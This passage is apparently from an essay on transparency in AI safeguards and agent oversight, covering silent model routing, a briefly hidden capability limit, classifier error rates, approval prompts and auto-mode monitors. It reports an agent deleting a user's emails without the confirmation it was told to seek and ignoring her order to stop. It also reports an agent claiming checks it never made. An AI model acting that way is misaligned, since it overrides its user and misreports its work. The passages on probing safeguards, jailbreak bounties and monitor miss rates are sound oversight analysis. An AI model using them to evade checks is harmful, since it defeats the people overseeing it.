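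Zheng and colleagues defend vagueness partly by comparing it with politeness, since people are also vague to avoid straining a relationship. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because friends know each other and share the convention. When a friend says that a new jacket is "certainly colourful", the owner usually understands. But a user who gets a vague answer from a model may reasonably think that the subject is vague, or that the model has little information about it.

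User ratings are a poor guide. The same participants preferred full answers to harmful requests, and that preference doesn't justify giving them. The ratings still matter, because companies use human preferences to train models. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they examined rarely used partial compliance, and that six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued it. If developers corrected this by training on ratings like these, they could unintentionally teach models to hide their refusals.

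### Adding a sentence about the limits

A model can give partial help and still say what it left out. The third answer in the filing cabinet table has the same useful content as the fourth, plus a few words about lock-picking. The experiment didn't test an answer like the third. Its closest condition was redirection, where the model declined openly and offered information on a related, safer topic. Because redirection differed from partial compliance in content as well as openness, its lower ratings don't show how much people mind being told about a limit when they get the same help.

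They would probably mind a little, since any mention of a refusal reminds them that they didn't get everything they wanted, but the benefit could be much larger. Suppose 100 people get the answer about ordering a key, and for ten of them the number has worn off the lock. An extra sentence mentioning the refusal takes each person three seconds to read, or five minutes in total. If it saves each of those ten 15 minutes of rewording the question, it saves two and a half hours in total.

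A model needs to be specific about what it has left out. If it says "I've left out how to pick the lock," the user knows what to look for. People would soon stop reading a sentence like "Some information may be limited for safety reasons," because it would fit under any answer. The explanation should usually come before the help, as in GPT-5's fireworks answer, because many people stop reading once they have something to try. In a long set of instructions, it would be better to mention a missing step where the step belongs.

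Naming the missing part can occasionally be dangerous, as in the chemical example. That is a reason for silence on a small number of subjects, but most partial answers don't involve them. In ordinary cases, a model can follow OpenAI's rule for legally required omissions and name the type of information it left out without revealing the content.

Nobody seems to have measured how often models mention what they held back. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec, which includes defaults on honesty. But a model could do well on honesty overall and still seldom mention what it held back. A more direct test would give models requests they are allowed to answer only in part, have experts list what each answer left out, and count how many of those omissions the model mentioned. It should also include requests that models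 are allowed to answer in full, to catch those that claim to be holding something back when they aren't. Researchers could then show the answers to ordinary users and ask whether anything was missing.

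## May a safeguard be hidden so that it cannot be probed?

When separate software checks a request to a language model and changes what happens next, users find out only if the company running the software tells them. OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly do, but in three cases between September 2025 and June 2026 they began making such changes without telling users. In the third case, Anthropic gave a reason why hiding the safeguard might be better for users.

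### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a separate automated check, usually a smaller AI model, that flags requests or answers as risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests, safeguards and known faults, describes a check with two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then rates how dangerous it is.

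OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90 per cent of cybersecurity material. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 88.8 per cent of the risky answers, but only 24.1 per cent of the answers it flagged were risky. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, so these figures don't show how often the second stage is wrong in daily use. OpenAI says it accepted flagging more harmless material in order to miss fewer dangerous requests.

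Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 harmless requests, or about 11 for each dangerous one it catches.

Users can also trigger a classifier with text they didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. A sentence deep in an attached report could therefore trigger a classifier.

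The company then has to decide what to do with the flagged request. Suppose a programmer at a clinic asks a model to look for weaknesses in the clinic's own login page, and the classifier wrongly flags it as an attack.

| Response | What she gets | What she can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An error or refusal | Something stopped her request |
| Fallback with notice | A less capable model's answer, with a label | Which model answered |
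| Fallback without notice | A less capable model's answer | Nothing, unless she checks a log |
| Covert degradation | A deliberately weakened answer from the model she chose | Nothing, even if the log names the model |

The last two may look the same to her, but after a fallback the other model still answers as well as it can.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was testing a router that sent sensitive or emotional messages to a stricter model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked.

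On the ten-level scale of automation, this is level 8, where the computer informs the user only on request. This disclosure is weak because people rarely ask about a switch they don't suspect. The switch also lasted only one message, so a user who asked a few messages later could easily have missed it.

OpenAI had announced this kind of routing in a blog post that month, as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". A user's technical review, cited by The Decoder, found that the router also redirected harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona.

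A large warning might well upset someone who had just described a crisis. A small label naming the model would have avoided that and shown everyone else why the tone had changed. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off. One complained that the model menu had become "basically UI theater".

### Codex requests answered by an older model

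The next case involved Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and this time OpenAI gave a general notice on the first day. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, stated that OpenAI's systems might route requests with "elevated cyber risk" to the older GPT-5.2. It also gave users a command for reporting mistakes and a way to apply for full access.

A week later, a subscriber found that Codex had become much slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. His post on the forum Hacker News, *Ask HN* (2026), included the log entry. OpenAI had recorded the switch, but few users would think to turn on logging and search the log for a model name.

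OpenAI said it made such switches because of its cybersecurity check. Some users also blamed a bug that had flagged the wrong accounts, which would explain why the check affected people doing ordinary work. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user posted what reads like a company statement but didn't name a source. The statement promised notices in all versions of Codex for people whose requests were being rerouted.

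Those notices had appeared by 30 April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described one in the product. Vaughan also collected false positives from users' reports, including one from somebody who was only tidying up a user interface. The notice let people find out about the classifier's mistakes without reading logs, though it didn't make the classifier more accurate.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

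Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in its launch post that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would handle requests that classifiers flagged as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The company promised to inform users "whenever this occurs" and estimated that it would happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

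The 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard, which the launch post didn't mention. It applied to requests about developing frontier models (the most capable language models), such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by altering the request or adjusting the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

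The system card gave general notice, but most customers would never read it. A customer who read only the launch post would reasonably have concluded that every fallback came with a notice and that nothing else limited the answers. The plan also fits badly with Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best, even though software outside the model would have caused the weakness.

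Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic told her that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June, Anthropic (2026) published a revised system card, whose changelog records that the safeguard now "triggers fallback to an Opus model".

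### The argument from probing

In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be "targeted more narrowly", so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

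Probing means sending many versions of a request to learn which ones the safeguard stops. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions, ordered from vague to explicit, and wants the most explicit one that gets through. If a notice appears whenever the safeguard stops a request, he can find that version in about ten tries by starting in the middle and halving the range each time.

Without notices, someone probing the safeguard has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the model has been degraded. Suppose the model fails at his task 20 per cent of the time normally and 40 per cent when degraded. He would need about 50 tries at each step to be reasonably sure which he was seeing, or about 500 altogether. That gives the company many more chances to notice him. He may also waste weeks on poor answers, much as a secretly banned spammer wastes time posting.

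A company that shows its safeguard therefore has to expect people to search it for gaps, and may have to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. These invented figures, for a million requests of which 100 are dangerous, show how many harmless requests it could end up blocking.

| Safeguard | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and hidden | 80 | 220 |
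| Narrow and visible, after probing | 20 | 220 |
| Broad and visible, after probing | 80 | 10,000 |

If these figures were right, hiding the safeguard would spare 9,780 harmless requests without letting any more dangerous ones through. Anthropic had reason to worry about blocking harmless requests. It acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A similarly broad block on machine learning would have affected many of the programmers who use Claude most.

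The argument is weaker when applied to the people this safeguard was meant to stop. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other AI developers who might have weaker safeguards. A company that trains frontier models has the staff and test sets to compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models, and it can make 500 tries. It could also learn what to look for from the system card. A student with one account would have had much more trouble detecting the safeguard.

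Anthropic had also chosen visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where it expected determined attackers and the possible harm was clearer. It said it was uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development was. It used secrecy mainly to release the model sooner without inconveniencing many people, which is a reasonable aim but a weaker justification than preventing an attack.

### What the secrecy would have cost users

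Critics objected both to hiding the safeguard and to the restriction itself, and making the safeguard visible addressed only the first complaint. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the company could use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else, which would increase Anthropic's power. That objection still applies when users see a notice. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

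The objection to hiding a safeguard starts with false positives. Suppose a student is building a small language model for a course, and the classifier mistakes her work for frontier development. She gets vague advice, spends a weekend on it and concludes that her idea was bad. Because she doesn't know the safeguard was applied, she can't appeal, and Anthropic never gets the complaint that could have helped it correct the classifier.

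The hidden safeguard in the table makes far fewer mistakes, but each one may do more harm. If a visible fallback wastes one minute of a user's time and a silent one wastes an hour, the 10,000 visible false positives waste about 167 hours and the 220 hidden mistakes waste 220 hours. With these figures, hiding the safeguard would save users time only if a silent mistake wasted less than about 45 times as much time as a visible one.

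Hidden degradation also makes research results unreliable. Suppose a researcher compares two models on 100 tasks about training code, and one model would normally solve 80. If a hidden safeguard affects 20 of the tasks and halves the success rate on those, the expected score falls to 72. She might report that the model is worse at programming, when the safeguard caused the eight-point drop. If the company labels each response the safeguard affects, she can report those tasks separately.

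A hidden safeguard could reduce trust in many more answers than it degrades. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, it would degrade 300 answers in a million. If the model also gave poor answers 5 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, there would be about 50,000 of those, and only about 0.6 per cent of all poor answers would be deliberate.

That average is little comfort to someone who works on machine learning, because Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from a few organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the million requests, or 1,000, nearly a third of their answers could be degraded. The real share would be lower if they sent more requests than that, as seems likely. But a user couldn't find out whether her organisation was one of them.

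Many unaffected users would therefore have reason to wonder whether their answers had been degraded. If users reran only 2 per cent of the ordinary poor answers to check for interference, they would make 1,000 unnecessary checks, more than three times the number of degraded answers. If notices were reliable, users could infer that an unlabelled poor answer was probably an ordinary one. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told his followers he was appalled that Anthropic could withdraw access "in an under the table fashion".

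Some critics called the policy sabotage, which suggests planting errors. Anthropic had written only of limiting effectiveness, and the system card passage that Willison quotes doesn't mention deliberate mistakes. But a user can't tell vague advice from wrong advice, and either could spoil an experiment. The user would presumably also pay Fable 5's full price in both cases.

### What replaced the hidden limits

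When one of Fable 5's fallback classifiers fires, what happens next depends on how the person reaches the model, according to the revised system card.

| Where the request is made | What happens | How the switch or block is disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | An Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| API, by default | Anthropic blocks the request | The response gives a reason and a category |
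| API, if the developer opts in | A chosen fallback model answers | The response records the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | An Opus model answers, with no option to change this | The software emits a session event |

Developers use the API to build Claude into their own products. The API's notice goes to the developer's software, so the person using the product sees it only if the developer passes it on. A travel company could receive a clear reason from Anthropic and show its customer "Something went wrong". A session event is similar, because it is a record that other software has to display. Anthropic made the safeguard visible to its direct customers, but can't be sure that everyone affected will see it.

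Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Fallbacks were already common in some technical work. Fable 5 fell back in 20.9 per cent of trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, compared with the launch estimate of under 5 per cent of ordinary sessions. The benchmark figure counts all fallbacks, and nothing suggests that the frontier-development safeguard caused most of them. Although these were test exercises, a programmer doing similar work could expect many more interruptions than the average customer.

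It also helps that someone could count them. If the safeguards had secretly made those answers worse, a tester would have seen a lower score without knowing why.

### How the classifiers improved

Anthropic published its first large correction on 7 August 2026. It had rewritten the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

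Most of the improvement came from narrowing what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the requests it blocks because they are close to dangerous ones, even though they are very likely harmless. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses, so outsiders can't judge how much, if at all, the change reduced safety.

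By autumn, the newer Opus 5.5 had a classifier for frontier development too. Flagged requests automatically go to Opus 5, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. If she turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she can either edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model.

Attackers probe a safeguard by editing a request and retrying it. Anthropic discourages this partly by charging for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks. But customers also pay when the classifier blocks a request by mistake, which is hard to justify unless such mistakes are rare or refunds are easy to get.

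Anthropic charges in only these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. So the frontier-development safeguard was among the company's most precise about three months after Anthropic made it visible. This is some evidence that a visible safeguard doesn't have to stay broad. But Anthropic published no rates, and the classifier may let more dangerous requests through than a hidden one would have. The original argument seems to have been right mainly about the first few weeks.

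OpenAI moved in a similar direction. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, Codex users see a message when a request needs additional safety checks. They can wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models through this control.

### Hidden rules with visible consequences

The current designs tell the user that a check affected her request, and often name the broad category, but keep secret the exact rules and the words that triggered the check. This gives an attacker less help than a full explanation would. The clinic programmer still learns enough to rephrase her question, use another model or complain.

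Each notice reveals one fact about where the safeguard's boundary lies, so the safeguard has to withstand some probing. Tests suggest this is difficult but possible. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a safeguard on many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short test.

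OpenAI's earlier monitor did worse, though the two companies used different tests, so the results don't give a fair ranking. Testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK institute developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the institute's jailbreak worked on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden requests. Companies can also open such tests to the public more easily when a safeguard is visible, because participants need to know whether they have got past it.

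A company can also look for probing across a whole account instead of judging each message alone. If a user sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything they send, including unrelated work. This makes systematic probing harder, but it also makes a false positive last longer. In a later article, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), Vaughan describes reports that words such as "token" and "scan" triggered flags that affected unrelated sessions and remained after users logged out.

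### Verified access and appeals

Sometimes the text of a request isn't enough to determine whether it is dangerous, even with a better classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. Verified access adds information about the person, so a company can relax its safeguards for a security team without relaxing them for everyone.

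OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of whole teams. A later OpenAI support page for its newer Daybreak programme lists hardware security keys among the things individuals should check, presumably because a stolen account with extra access would be valuable. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences organisations.

These programmes work best for people with an employer and a recognised profession. A student or an amateur may have an equally good reason for asking but less evidence of it. The programmes can also fail the people who need them most. A poster in the Hacker News thread reported that rerouting had returned even though he was verified. Vaughan describes cases in which accounts wrongly flagged by the classifier were blocked from the verification process.

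Verification is also less useful for the limits on frontier development. An identity check can show that a biologist works at a hospital, which makes a harmless purpose more likely. But if it shows that an engineer works for a rival AI company, it confirms that she is one of the people Anthropic wants to restrict. Anthropic's help page lists programmes for cybersecurity and biology but none for frontier development.

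An appeal can help people whom verification leaves out if someone can change the result. Both companies invite feedback on mistaken blocks. OpenAI warns that a thumbs-down helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately remove checks from an account. For repeated problems, it asks users to send support the exact message, the time, the model and, if available, the request ID. Someone whose answer had been secretly degraded would have no message to quote and wouldn't know which request to report.

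A useful appeal would restore access while a person reviews the case, at least for lower-risk requests, and would clear the account's flags if the classifier was wrong. The company could publish how many appeals succeed without revealing its detection rules. It would also learn from appeals which harmless work the classifier keeps blocking, which it can't learn from the classifier's confidence.

### Outside audit

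An outside auditor could examine a safeguard's detection rules without publishing them. This would be especially useful for limits on frontier development, because Anthropic competes with some of the people it restricts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the hidden policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's own assurance that it stops only dangerous work is unlikely to persuade anyone who already suspects this.

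Auditing the safeguard would be manageable. If it affected 300 requests per million, 100 million requests would produce 30,000 cases. An auditor could review a random sample of 400 to estimate the share of false positives to within about five percentage points. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so the records should exist, but customers would need assurances about who could read them.

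Existing outside tests mostly measure how often a safeguard misses an attack. The UK institute, for example, tried to get dangerous requests past both companies' safeguards. Such tests don't measure how many students and clinic programmers a safeguard stops by mistake. An audit would need to measure both, or a company could pass it by blocking nearly everything.

Even a good audit wouldn't tell the student that her own answer was affected. A delayed notice could, though if it came a month later she would already have lost her weekend. An attacker would also have to wait a month for the result of each probe. But he could send all 1,000 versions at once, so the delay would slow him down only if the company also limited how much each account could send.

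Secrecy may still be justified in rare cases, much as EU law exempts bulk commercial spam from the duty to notify. A company could reasonably hide a check while it investigates someone who appears to be planning a serious attack, because a notice might prompt them to switch accounts. It would need evidence about that person, a time limit and an outside reviewer. Fable 5's hidden limits applied to a whole field of work, had no announced end date and relied on a classifier that users couldn't correct. For a safeguard that broad, the company should show the fallback, even if that means more false positives or releasing the model a few weeks later.

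## How much of an agent's work should its user see?

An agent may take hundreds of steps before it answers, whereas a safeguard that reroutes a request changes one answer. A user who looked at every step would lose most of the time she hoped to save by using the agent.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges tax twice. The agent reads files, makes a plan, edits the code, runs commands to test it, and sends the new version to her team's shared server. The software could show her something different at each stage.

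| Stage | What she could see | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A live line, such as "Reading tax.py" | Stop the agent if it is looking in the wrong place |
| Planning | The plan, with a request for approval | Correct a misunderstanding before anything changes |
| Editing | A comparison of the old and new code | Reject particular changes |
| Running commands | An approval prompt for each command | Prevent a harmful one |
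| Sending | An approval prompt that names the destination | Keep a mistake from reaching other people |
| Afterwards | A short summary and an action log | Decide whether to look closer, and trace a fault |

An approval prompt asks the user for permission before the agent takes a step, and it is reliable only if the software around the agent enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and kept going when she told it to stop.

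Many users don't look at every step. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey in which only 30.8 per cent of software practitioners said they reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

### Claude Code's missing file names

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to print the name of each file it read. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes the complaints that followed in February.

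Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the team's reasons for the new display on the forum Hacker News. The first version could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but newer models often worked for minutes, hours or days, and their output flooded the screen. At one line per file, a run that read 400 files would fill eight screens of 50 lines. Cherny said the team had used the new display internally for over a month and that most users preferred it.

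Some developers in the Hacker News thread wanted to see file names for only the first few seconds. One explained that files containing the word "payment" could belong to several unrelated parts of a business. Once this developer knew the agent had picked the right part, they moved on to other work. Another said that seeing the names had let them interrupt early, saving thousands of tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs. File names can also reveal a security problem, such as an agent opening a list of passwords when its task is to change a logo.

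"Read 3 files" takes up space without giving the user anything to act on, unlike the signal strength on a phone. Nobody in the thread seemed to know what to do with a file count.

A developer who uses a screen reader had a more serious objection. Sighted people can skip text they don't need, but this developer has to listen to every line in order. The old display gave a small, useful amount of information, while the new one offered either almost none or far too much.

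The team responded by changing "verbose mode" to show file names without the agent's reasoning. This gave most of the critics roughly what they had asked for, but under a name they associated with a flood of text. Another developer built a tool that recovers the details from logs that Claude Code already saved on the user's computer. A log helps someone work out later why the agent went wrong, but it's a poor way to stop the agent in the first three seconds. A better default might show file names at the start of a run and whenever the agent moves to a new part of the project, and only counts the rest of the time.

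Developers also complained about losing the agent's reasoning text. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes such complaints at workshops in London in May. One person in the Hacker News thread had found the text useful because the model sometimes wrote that it needed to check something and then didn't. But *Let the Agent Do It?* found that such text helps only people who can keep up with and understand it, both of which get harder as runs get longer.

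### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent by August 2026. As with doctors' overrides, neither figure proves that people had stopped reading them, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a single command. Users probably rejected some of the plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous.

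An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides more direct evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits the research on habituation, though it may also arise partly because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

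Participants did much better in the experiment on user-written permission rules, where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the software handled permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
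| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Followed rules the user had written | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to read the prompts. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce their trip publicly.

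When the model removed eight harmless prompts, people blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without looking after too many prompts, suggests they would block more, but perhaps 18 prompts were too few to tire anyone. The user-written rules removed few decisions because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

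The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of how users' oversight habits develop. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users may be better at spotting trouble, but users who no longer approve each step also have to interrupt to stop one. According to the reprint, Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their own preferences.

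Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. But the median turn was still about 45 seconds, so many users could have watched a typical turn from start to finish.

Sandboxing avoids many permission prompts by running the agent in an isolated space where it can't do much damage. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

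### Letting a second model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model takes over most approvals. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, a fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the fast check flags.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier steps. If the agent proposes canceling job "abc123", the second model can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

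Anthropic published these error rates for the original version.

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 actions in real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, out of 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check prevents most needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for real actions could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

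Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that paid testers had approved. The testers, who judged the same commands, stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943. Asking people about every command would therefore have added a lot of work for almost no extra protection.

That comparison is less relevant to someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a user, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic also benefits commercially from longer runs. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so a model could probably recognise them more easily than real mistakes.

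Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so their tasks may have differed, and another model graded the harm. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements.

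Auto mode became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A user who returns to a finished task should be able to see what auto mode blocked, because several blocks may mean that the agent misunderstood her, even if nothing harmful happened.

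### Can people find an agent's mistakes?

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system of the same name that lets a person supervise a web-browsing agent. The person can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve risky steps. Developers label each kind of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The system asks for approval before actions labeled "always", allows those labeled "never", and uses a model to decide when to ask about the rest.

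In a test with 12 people, several wanted approval prompts for payments, and one mentioned sending emails as another case. Six thought a prompt was unnecessary for adding something to a shopping cart. Participants also wanted options besides yes and no, because sometimes the right answer was to do something else.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people caught this system's mistakes. They apparently started with the same 12 people, who supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the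 right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of presenting a finished task to 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before.

| Display | Correct judgements overall | Correct when the agent was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 57% | 39% | 390 seconds |
| Text linked to evidence | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

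Each display was used with different tasks, so this isn't a fair ranking. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it copied the wrong price. A list of assumptions might say "the family doesn't live in Washington state", which a parent can check at once.

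For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such a list to the original display and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. With the new display they were right 77 per cent of the time and took 221 seconds, compared with 73 per cent and 233 seconds with the old one.

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The researchers suspect that rows of green ticks made people too confident. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives developers little reason to assume that a tidier display will help people find errors.

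*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which programmers had similar trouble. Each of 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

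They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being used to the tool. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with agents made no clear difference.

A third type of task had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The samples are small, but a failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. An agent that usually succeeds may therefore lose its reviewer's attention soon after each mistake.

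Users who watch an agent live can also miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants saw an agent's written plan beside the screen it was operating. Eight of them described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. A live view may be enough to notice that the agent is on the wrong website, but it's a poor way to check every price.

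Planning may be a better time to involve people. *Magentic-UI* tested this with a model simulating a user who knew a good way to solve each problem. The agent completed 51.9 per cent of tasks with the simulated user's help and 30.3 per cent without it, and asked for help during only 10 per cent of tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, and a real user often won't know in advance how to solve the problem.

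### Checkpoints and undo

Since people miss many errors at the time, it helps if they can reverse them later by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work at a particular moment. Programmers already have something similar in version control, software that keeps earlier versions of their files. Anthropic relies on version control when it lets Claude Code edit project files without approval.

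A command that resets a project can destroy any changes a developer hasn't saved in version control. Auto mode now checks for such changes before it allows the command.

Frequent checkpoints let users keep more good work when they undo a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake at step 12 of 40 and the only checkpoint is at the start, undoing it means losing all 40 steps. With a checkpoint before every step, the user can keep the first 11 and run the rest again. Four participants in the Magentic-UI test asked for something like this.

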